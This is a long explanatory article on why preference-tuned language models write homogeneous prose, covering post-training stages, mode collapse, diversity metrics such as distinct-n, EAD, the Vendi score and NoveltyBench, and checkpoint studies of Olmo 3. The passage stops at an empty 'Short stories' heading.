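# Stylistic sameness in preference-tuned AI prose: how it is measured, traced and found in human writing

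## What preference tuning is, and three claims about the prose it produces

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants are language models that their developers have trained further, first to answer questions and then to give answers people prefer. Preference tuning is the part of that training that relies on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. It helped make chatbots pleasant to use, but critics also blame it for prose that is polished, hedged and much the same from one answer to the next. This complaint combines several claims, some about machines and some about people, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build an assistant.

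### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model made by Meta. Its continuation of "The president of the united states in 2006 was" begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to a governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties, like a badly scraped web page. The answer from Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, contains only Bush's name and the dates of his presidency.

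Post-training is everything between those two. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods carried over to ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3 used around a million examples, most of them written by other language models such as GPT-4o. A new model can therefore pick up an older model's style before preference tuning begins.

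Preference tuning comes next, either by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or by a shorter method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Many developers then add reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether the answer is right. For the models behind *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for telling which texts a model was trained on, this stage used two sets of mathematics problems and instructions that a simple rule can verify. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, which a program can check without judging the poem's quality.

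Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that models learn form from SFT, taste from preference tuning, and judgement from RLVR. Lambert also describes preference tuning as largely about style, and writes in the Interconnects newsletter essay *Why AI writing is mid* that the chatty manner of current assistants comes almost entirely from post-training. These are useful impressions from people who train models, but post-training has several parts, and the claim about chattiness doesn't specify which part is responsible.

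The order of the stages has also become more complicated. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through SFT, then RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 filtered samples, then a final round that combined checkable and preference rewards. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one final model, which learns from the specialists' corrections to its own text. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3. A stylistic habit in the finished model could have come from any of these stages.

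### What raters see

In the classic form of preference tuning, a paid rater reads a prompt and two answers side by side and marks the better one. Some interfaces allow a tie. Others use an eight-point scale with no midpoint, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers generally keep only the winner and loser. To speed up the work, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for 33,000 prompts, and their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Companies also collect votes from ordinary users, which can be noisy. In one pair that ChatGPT showed Lambert, for example, the two answers had almost the same content.

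Raters choose the best of the answers on the screen, so the winner can still be wrong if the others are worse. If a warm opening line helps an answer slightly, answers with that line win slightly more often. Raters don't see what the model wrote for other prompts, so they can't penalize it for using the same line repeatedly. The model can therefore lose variety even if no rater wanted it to.

Preference pairs can also be made without a human rater, so that nobody's taste in prose directly decides which answer is better. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Allen Institute made 125,000 of the pairs for Olmo 3 by treating an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. For another portion, GPT-4.1 chose among answers from a pool of 23 open models.

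### What a reward model does

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so RLHF uses a stand-in. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, it should win 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities.

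The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable. With no restraint, this process tends to drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

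where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how strictly the penalty applies.

This trade-off has an exact solution. The ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model used two opening lines equally often, and raters favour the first 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. With β at 1, the tuned model also uses the first line 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the first line appears in more than 99% of answers and a mild preference among raters removes nearly all the variety. Actual training runs stop short of the ideal, so these numbers illustrate a tendency and aren't a forecast for any particular model.

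DPO aims at the same solution as RLHF without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Switching from RLHF to DPO makes training much simpler, but it doesn't remove the sharpening in the example above, which comes from the objective the two methods share.

### Sampling and temperature

Variety also depends on sampling, which is separate from training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is why the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs.

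Temperature (T) is a setting that changes the draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Three candidate words with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% keep those values at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable word. Any model, including a base model, looks repetitive at a low enough temperature, so comparing two models' variety means little unless the settings match.

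### Three claims

People who complain that AI prose is "all the same" may mean that one model's outputs resemble each other, so that twenty identical requests produce much the same text each time. They may mean that the outputs differ from human writing in the same recognisable ways, so that even a single text can be identified as AI-written. Or they may mean that human writing is now becoming more like AI prose.

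An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false. A newspaper prints readers' restaurant reviews, and someone has a language model write some too. The only measurement is each review's average number of words per sentence. Each cell below gives the average over all the reviews and, in brackets, the range that covers most of them.

| Invented case | Model's reviews | Readers' reviews, 2020 | Readers' reviews, 2026 |
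|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 15 (14 to 16) | 15 (8 to 22) | 15 (8 to 22) |
| Displaced model | 24 (17 to 31) | 15 (8 to 22) | 15 (8 to 22) |
| Moving readers | 24 (17 to 31) | 15 (8 to 22) | 24 (17 to 31) |

The narrow model's reviews all average close to 15 words per sentence. That is also the readers' average, so any one of the reviews would pass for a reader's, and the sameness is noticeable only across many of them. The displaced model's reviews vary as much as the readers' do, but a single review that averages 28 words per sentence is almost certainly the model's.

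Where the readers' writing has shifted, the model's prose is as varied as theirs and ordinary compared with what they write in 2026. Compared with the reviews of 2020, it looks displaced again, so the result depends on the date of the human text. The table also doesn't show the cause. Readers may have picked up longer sentences from the model, or an editor may have asked for longer sentences in 2022 and the model's developers may have trained it on the newspaper.

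Readers could also grow more alike if their average stayed at 15 while the range shrank to between 13 and 17. That would be homogenization, meaning a fall in the variation among texts by different writers or from different runs of a model. It would not be evidence that anyone was imitating a machine.

Discussions of the subject mix these claims. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, describes a loss of diversity after post-training, then says that outputs start to sound like "AI slop" or "ChatGPTese". The first is a narrower range of outputs and the second is a shift in their average style, so evidence of one does not establish the other. Preference tuning could plausibly cause both, since the sharpening narrows the range and the raters' tastes determine what it narrows to.

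Lambert's explanation in the Interconnects essay has a similar gap. Lambert argues that developers tune for an average user, and that averaging over many people's preferences suppresses quirks. People who produce training data for a fixed fee per item also have little reason to spend time on demanding prose. This is a reasonable explanation of why the output would be narrow and easy to read, but it does not predict any particular tic, meaning a word or construction that a model uses far more often than people do.

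### "Mode collapse" and "slop"

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, sometimes produced the same handful of pictures over and over. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and the generator had collapsed onto a few of them. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, 2022) popularised the term for language models. janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a later model that follows instructions.

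text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply to the question "are bugs real?" on every run at temperature 1, saying that there is no one answer, and it assigned many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 put from about 10% to 70% on a single number, usually 97, 33 or 42 depending on the wording. But text-davinci-002 also produced a fairly even spread of numbers when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter.

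Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the text changed little, and at 1.9 it became incoherent. Suppose, for example, that one token has a probability of 99% and a hundred others share the remaining 1% equally. A temperature of 1.4 still leaves that token at about 88%. A temperature of 1.9 lowers it to about 56%, but raises all hundred alternatives by the same factor, including the nonsensical ones.

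Conjecture published the post on 8 November 2022 with the title "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Eleven days later, janus retracted "due to RLHF". In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus explained that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF and that OpenAI had used a different method with the same human feedback data. OpenAI's documentation later described that method as SFT on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and identifies the next model, davinci-003, as a true RLHF model.

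The best-known early example of collapse "due to RLHF" came from a model whose last stage was SFT, though RLHF may still have contributed. The top-scoring outputs it was trained on came from earlier models whose training OpenAI had not described, and it could have inherited their habits. janus also continued to think that RLHF can cause collapse, partly because Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had described a model so heavily optimised for positive sentiment that all its stories ended up at a wedding party. But a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and found cases where an RLHF model spread its probabilities more evenly than a base model did. Comparisons between finished commercial models could not establish whether RLHF was the cause, because outsiders did not know what data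 each model had learned from.

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later rubbish in general. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines the current sense as digital content of low quality, "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025. Zimmer (2026) reported in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* that the society had considered "AI slop" a year earlier, and that by 2025 "slop" could stand alone, with the AI part understood.

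Oxford's definition of slop, quoted in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), depends more on readers' judgment. It covers material from a language model that people often view as low-quality, inaccurate or unwanted. Shaib and colleagues add that human writing can also strike readers as slop, and that people often read AI text without judging it to be slop. None of the dictionary definitions requires the texts to resemble one another, so a thousand false news stories, each in a different style, would qualify.

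## How to measure the variety of a model's writing

Researchers test whether a model's outputs resemble one another by giving it the same prompt many times, scoring how much the answers differ, and comparing that score with a baseline. The score means little alone, because people repeat one another too and each metric detects only some kinds of difference.

### Prompts and baseline

Prompts for measuring variety must allow different answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such prompts for their benchmark, *NoveltyBench*, asking for a random choice, one of many correct facts, a piece of creative writing or an opinion. They added 1,000 requests that users had sent to ChatGPT and that GPT-4o had judged open to several good answers. On a sample of 100 requests, the team's judgement matched GPT-4o's 85% of the time.

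The right baseline to compare a model with depends on the question. An earlier checkpoint shows what one round of training changed, and a base model shows what post-training as a whole changed. Human answers show whether the model is more uniform than people are. Eight NoveltyBench researchers answered the 100 prompts themselves, and they named eight different cars when asked for the best car to get in 2023. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. The eight researchers all worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more. But one person asked the same question ten times would probably name the same car each time, so human answers are the right baseline only if the model should vary as a population does.

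Models can also be more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the average similarity between two of a model's answers by the average similarity between two human answers. For example, if people split evenly among four answers and a model splits evenly between two, two human answers match 25% of the time and two model answers match 50% of the time. The ratio is 2, which means the model has half as many effective choices. On three opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio below 1 means more variety than people show, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did.

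### Samples and settings

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give a full example of the procedure. They compared 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. They set top-p to 0.95, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Some versions write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team removed this before scoring.

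All 13 versions ran at the same settings, with a temperature below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. This probably makes the base model look less varied than in normal use. Top-p can matter just as much, since a top-p of 0.95 removes every alternative to a token with a probability of 99%. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 to give each model a good chance of showing variety. Repeating the measurement at several temperatures shows whether a gap between two models depends on the setting.

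Small samples miss rare answers. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and an 81% chance in 32. Some metrics also cannot exceed the number of samples, so three different answers out of ten is a very different result from three out of a hundred. Extra samples for one prompt don't show how the model handles other prompts, so it is usually better to use some of those samples on more prompts.

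### One prompt or many

A model can lack variety in its answers to one prompt or in its writing as a whole. If D is any of the metrics below, the two measurements are

per-prompt variety = average over prompts of D(all the answers to that prompt)

across-prompt variety = D(one answer to each prompt, pooled together)

A model with one fixed poem about spring, one about war and one about bread has no per-prompt variety, but its across-prompt variety may look high. Another model might pick at random from twenty stock openings, whatever the topic. Its openings would look varied in ten answers to a single prompt, and only a pool of answers to many prompts would show how often the same twenty recur.

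Much of the variation in across-prompt scores comes from the prompts. Answers about tax law and answers about penguins differ in content even if their style is identical. A researcher comparing two models should therefore give both the same prompts and look at the difference between their scores.

### Counting repeated words

The simplest metrics measure lexical diversity by counting n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. Take two invented outputs:

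- Time is a quiet river
- Time is a patient weaver

Each sentence has four bigrams (runs of two words), eight in total. "Time is" and "is a" appear in both, so there are six different bigrams and the score is 6/8, or 0.75. Two identical sentences of this length would score 4/8, or 0.5.

Longer texts score lower on this metric even if the writing is just as varied. Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, each equally likely. A hundred draws give about 95 different words, for a score of 0.95. A thousand draws give about 632, for a score of 0.63, though nothing about the source has changed. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this with the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD):

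EAD = N / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the size of the vocabulary. One random draw misses a given word with probability (V − 1)/V, and C draws all miss it with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. The denominator is therefore the expected number of different words in C random draws. Both of the texts above have an EAD of about 1.

Liu and colleagues checked the two scores against human ratings of ten dialogue systems. On one dataset, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.42 for the plain score and 0.62 for EAD. The difference was smaller on another dataset, at 0.62 and 0.65. EAD corrects for length only approximately because real words are not equally common, and on text from Twitter it still fell as length increased. Cutting all the answers to the same length and scoring them again is a useful extra check.

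Both scores also fall when a model repeats itself within a single answer, such as by writing the same sentence forty times, even if its other answers have nothing in common.

### Comparing meanings

Semantic diversity usually relies on embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual score is

mean pairwise distance = average over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

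Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, point out that any measure of similarity between two texts can become a diversity score by comparing every pair in a set of answers. A set of 16 answers has 120 pairs.

The mean pairwise distance becomes less informative as variety grows. If a large set of outputs splits evenly into m unrelated groups, the mean is about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.88 for eight and 0.94 for sixteen. Doubling the number of groups from eight to sixteen therefore raises the score by only about 0.06.

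Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, offer an alternative that can be read as an effective number of different outputs. The researcher puts the similarities between all n outputs in a table K, with 1 on the diagonal, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result. Then

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × ln λ)

where an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose that outputs A and B are identical, C and D are identical, and the two pairs are completely unlike each other:

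| K | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector without turning it. Multiplying K/4 by the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) gives (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), the same vector at half the length, so 1/2 is an eigenvalue. The vector (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a second eigenvalue of 1/2, and the other two are zero. The sum of λ × ln λ over these eigenvalues is −ln 2, so the score is exp(ln 2) = 2, which matches the number of different outputs among the four.

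If three outputs are identical and the fourth is unlike them, the eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4 and the score is 1.75. The score is below 2 because one kind of output is more common than the other. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, called the order, that changes how much this imbalance affects the score. The original score has an order of 1. In this example, an order of 0.1 gives 1.97 and an infinite order gives 1.33. The paper recommends low orders for measuring variety, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and the infinite order for detecting duplicates.

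Real embeddings rarely give a similarity of exactly zero, so the Vendi score isn't a literal count of ideas. If every pair among sixteen outputs has a similarity of 0.5, the score is about 7. Two studies that use different embedding models can get different scores from the same texts.

### Counting contradictions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) introduced its use as a measure of variety. In a version that Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used for summaries, an NLI model estimates probabilities for pairs of sentences from different outputs, and

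NLI diversity = 1 − average of (probability of implication − probability of contradiction)

The score runs from 0, if every sentence implies the one it is paired with, to 2, if every pair is contradictory. "The shop closes at five" and "The shop never closes" would score close to 2. Two sentences about unrelated things score about 1, so contradictory answers count as more varied than unrelated ones.

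That may suit questions of opinion, where embeddings can place "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair" close together. But contradictions can also be mistakes. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues found that one version still gave contradictory answers to questions about values after its embedding diversity had fallen steeply. They could not tell whether the answers reflected a range of views or were incoherent.

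### Counting useful differences

NoveltyBench counts answers that differ in a way a user would care about. Two answers belong to the same group if someone who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to apply it automatically. The model compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers.

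GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored highest at 6.7. Smaller models usually gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family, though the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored above the 70-billion one. Newer systems have replaced most of these 20 models, so the results reflect early 2025.

When three of the larger models had their earlier answers in context and had to give a different one, their answers were roughly as varied as those of the eight people. A low score therefore describes what a model tends to write in separate conversations, though the model may be able to write with much more variety.

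The automatic judge is a weak point. Its accuracy on the 100 remaining pairs is 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. A single error can split one group into two or merge two into one, so small differences between models mean little.

A count of groups also ignores quality. The second NoveltyBench score supposes that a user who has seen one answer asks for another with probability p, which the team set to 0.8:

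utility_k = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × sum over i of p^(i−1) × (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

A reward model rates each answer's quality from 1 to 10. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8, gets a utility of 1.8. Ten different answers with a quality of 5 get a utility of 5. Llama 3.2 1B had a utility of 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3, which means that much of its variety was of little use.

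### Incoherent text that looks diverse

Random characters would score well on most of these metrics. This matters most when the baseline is a base model, because base models often ignore the request or produce something unusable. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem with 108 open-ended programming tasks, where a computer can check whether each program runs and whether two programs behave alike. The base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, though very few of its programs worked.

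Their alternative, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different working programs divided by the number of samples. Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work, with 6 different behaviours among them. It scores 6/32, or 0.19. A tuned model that writes 30 working programs with 10 different behaviours, also from 32 samples, scores 10/32, or 0.31. The tuned model produces more usable variety, but its working programs repeat each other more often. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern when comparing preference-tuned models with SFT models. Effective semantic diversity suits a programmer looking for ideas, but a researcher asking whether training narrowed the model also needs to measure variety among the working programs alone.

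One version of the score compares pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different, so mistakes can still raise the score.

Stories have no such test, so GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. Each pair's score was the difference between the two stories multiplied by both quality ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Two weak stories with a difference of 0.6 and quality ratings of 0.5 score 0.15, while two good stories with a difference of 0.4 and ratings of 0.9 score 0.32. The combined score can therefore rise while the stories become more alike, as it did in this experiment. Reporting quality and variety separately as well is safer.

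### When words and meanings disagree

Lexical and semantic diversity scores can move in opposite directions. "She hated the film" and "She loved the film" have opposite meanings but share the bigram "the film", so only five of their six bigrams are distinct. "She hated the film" and "He couldn't stand that movie" mean nearly the same thing but share no bigrams. A model that moved from the first kind of variation to the second would gain lexical diversity and lose semantic diversity.

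Tevet and Berant tested whether the metrics could detect differences in content. They asked people to write sets of replies that used varied wording but had either similar or different content. In one set, the replies to a question about the first 20 minutes of a film included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and other ways of saying that nothing had happened. Counts of distinct n-grams could not separate sets with similar content from those with varied content. Embedding metrics did better, and human raters did much better still, although people find it hard to judge more than ten texts at once. The n-gram scores followed temperature closely, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature affects a text's form more than its content.

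In the Olmo 3 study, EAD on short-story prompts rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning version, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who reported only EAD would have concluded that post-training made the stories far more varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude instead that the tuned model expresses much the same content in varied words. Some of the rise in EAD may be due to repetition in the base model's stories, since base models tend to get stuck in loops at low temperatures and repetition lowers EAD. Reading a few dozen of the stories would help to settle this.

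Neither n-gram metrics nor embedding similarity measures style well. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the first as measures of form and the second as a measure of content. Travel guides to ten cities could have distant embeddings even if each one opened with a rhetorical question and closed with the same kind of moral. A recipe and a poem that contains the same recipe might have close embeddings even though their styles differ.

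One way to measure variety in sentence structure is to replace each word with its part of speech before counting. "The old clock ticked softly" and "A young dog barked loudly" share no words, so all eight of their bigrams are distinct. Both follow the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, verb, adverb, so only four of the eight part-of-speech bigrams are distinct, and the score falls from 1 to 0.5. Other metrics compare whole syntax trees. These methods detect repeated grammar but would miss a shared tone or repeated use of certain metaphors.

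### The effect of chat templates

A chat template is the set of markers, normally hidden from users, that chat software places around a message to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, ran five chat models on nine tasks, once with the full template and once with the bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story completions, the mean embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. They also asked for 1,024 random news headlines. Most of those written with the template were about science, while the bare instruction also produced many about sport, health and politics.

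Variety stayed below the bare-instruction level even when the team replaced the special markers with meaningless ones or used plain "user" and "assistant" labels, so the special markers were not the only cause. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found a similar effect across fourteen models. The models' metaphors about time were mostly rivers and weavers with templates, and much more varied without them.

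The effect has exceptions. When Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model themselves, its travel and book recommendations were more varied with the template than without it. Removing the template can also make answers worse. On 805 general questions, a reward model scored the same Llama model's answers higher with the template, perhaps because the bare instruction did not match the format the Llama model was trained on.

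Many comparisons give the tuned model a chat template and the base model none, so they change both the training and the format. Testing each model with and without the template separates the two effects. The base model has not learned what the template's markers mean, so its templated answers need a quality check before they count as varied.

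## How to find the training stage at which variety is lost

If a finished assistant writes in a narrow range of ways, any stage of its post-training could be responsible. To find which one, researchers give the same prompts, at the same settings, to checkpoints saved during post-training and see where the diversity score drops.

### Comparing checkpoints

The usual way to report the result is as a share of the base model's variety:

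loss at a stage = (score before the stage − score after it) / score of the base model

Karouzos and colleagues measured the mean embedding distance between stories that Olmo 3 models wrote for the same prompt. In one line of models, the distance was 0.540 for the base model, 0.240 after SFT and 0.205 after preference tuning. SFT removed 56% of the base model's variety, and preference tuning removed another 6%.

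A late training stage can only remove variety that earlier stages left. Preference tuning lowered the score from 0.240 to 0.205, a loss of 15% of what remained at that point. Reporting both percentages shows whether a late stage had a mild effect or had little left to remove.

Each checkpoint must also be trained from the one before it. Shypula and colleagues compared models including Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which went through RLHF, and Tülu 2, an SFT model that another laboratory built from the same base. A difference between those two could come from RLHF or from the laboratories' different data. The paper's Llama 3.1 comparison is cleaner because it includes Tülu 3 checkpoints from successive stages.

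In an early comparison of this kind, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and then applied RLHF to the SFT model. For each of 500 inputs, they drew 16 summaries at a temperature of 1 and scored their wording, embeddings and how often they contradicted one another.

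The RLHF model's summaries of any one text were substantially less varied than the SFT model's. On some metrics, its summaries of different texts were also more alike, which suggests that it wrote in a similar style whatever the text was about.

This was good evidence that RLHF can narrow a model's output. But the comparison began with the SFT model, so it couldn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) followed each stage of training and found that SFT and reward-based training affected different kinds of diversity. It separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, since a model may have many likely wordings for each sentence and still tell the same story every time.

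### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint for every stage of Olmo 3, in three lines from one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and were fine-tuned on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO.

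Karouzos and colleagues gave these models 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, writing stories and conversing about contested topics. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and the models answered each prompt 16 times. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at SFT and DPO, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO |
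|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | −38 | −23 |
| Short stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Conversations about contested topics | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |

RLVR then added 4 points in the Think line and removed 5 in the Instruct line, leaving the final models with 38% and 34% of the base model's semantic diversity, respectively. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

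In the Think line, almost all of the loss came at SFT. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed 37% of what was left. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between tasks. DPO caused most of the loss in the Instruct line's news summaries but very little in its stories.

The low sampling temperature of 0.6 doesn't explain these losses. Moving the base model from its recommended settings to the ones used in the experiment lowered its semantic diversity by only 11% on average.

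### Training data or training method

Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in the same order, so the method alone can't explain why DPO removed 4% of the variety in the Think line and 23% in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The Think models were trained to imitate only two teachers, whose answers probably covered a narrow range, so there was little variety left for DPO to remove. The Instruct models were trained on more sources and had more variety when DPO began.

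Instruct SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, not from the base model, so the 38% loss is a net figure. The first round of SFT removed 62% of the variety, and the second restored 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that SFT has no fixed effect on variety, because it lowered the score with one dataset and raised it with another. But a second round of training might have restored some variety whatever data it used. A cleaner experiment would start both the Think and Instruct models from the base model and change only the SFT data.

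In their earlier study of domain shift, Karouzos and colleagues came closer to this by varying the method and the data separately. After SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-8B produced summaries with a semantic diversity of 0.46. Adding DPO with human preferences lowered it to 0.24, so preference tuning narrowed the output even when both the SFT data and the preferences came from people.

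In other runs, a larger teacher model wrote a new summary of each news article, and the training data ranked this summary above the human one. Semantic diversity fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for DPO and the other methods that learn from stored preference data. With the same teacher, it remained higher, at 0.22 and 0.25, for two reinforcement learning methods, which train on the model's own attempts. Diversity therefore depended on both the data and the method.

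The teacher summarised news and the human data came from Reddit, so these runs changed the subject matter as well as the author. This may account for some of the gap. When the SFT data mixed human-written Reddit and news summaries, semantic diversity was 0.31, lower than 0.46 but still about four times the score with the teacher's summaries.

The student also learned a template from the teacher, whose summaries tended to open with "The article discusses" and continue with phrases such as "The author argues". This pattern appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries, about 10% of the student's and about 0.2% of the human ones. A language model judge scored the student's summaries highly because each was fluent and the judge rated each one separately.

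The RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of their variety because they changed so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Most of their rewards concerned mathematics, code or following instructions, so there was little pressure on their fiction to change. But reinforcement learning can sharply narrow a model's output on the tasks it rewards. On GSM8K, RLVR removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line, more than any other stage after SFT.

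The DPO figures for Olmo 3 also do not measure the effect of human taste, because many of its preference pairs came from treating a large model's answer as better than a tiny model's.

Another possible cause is the format of the answers. The Think models write out their reasoning first, which might lead them to the same answer each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. They concluded that this did not restore any variety, and their scores support that for most tasks, but not for summaries. In summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The quality of the summaries also fell steeply, so some of the recovered variety may have come from poor writing.

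### Short stories

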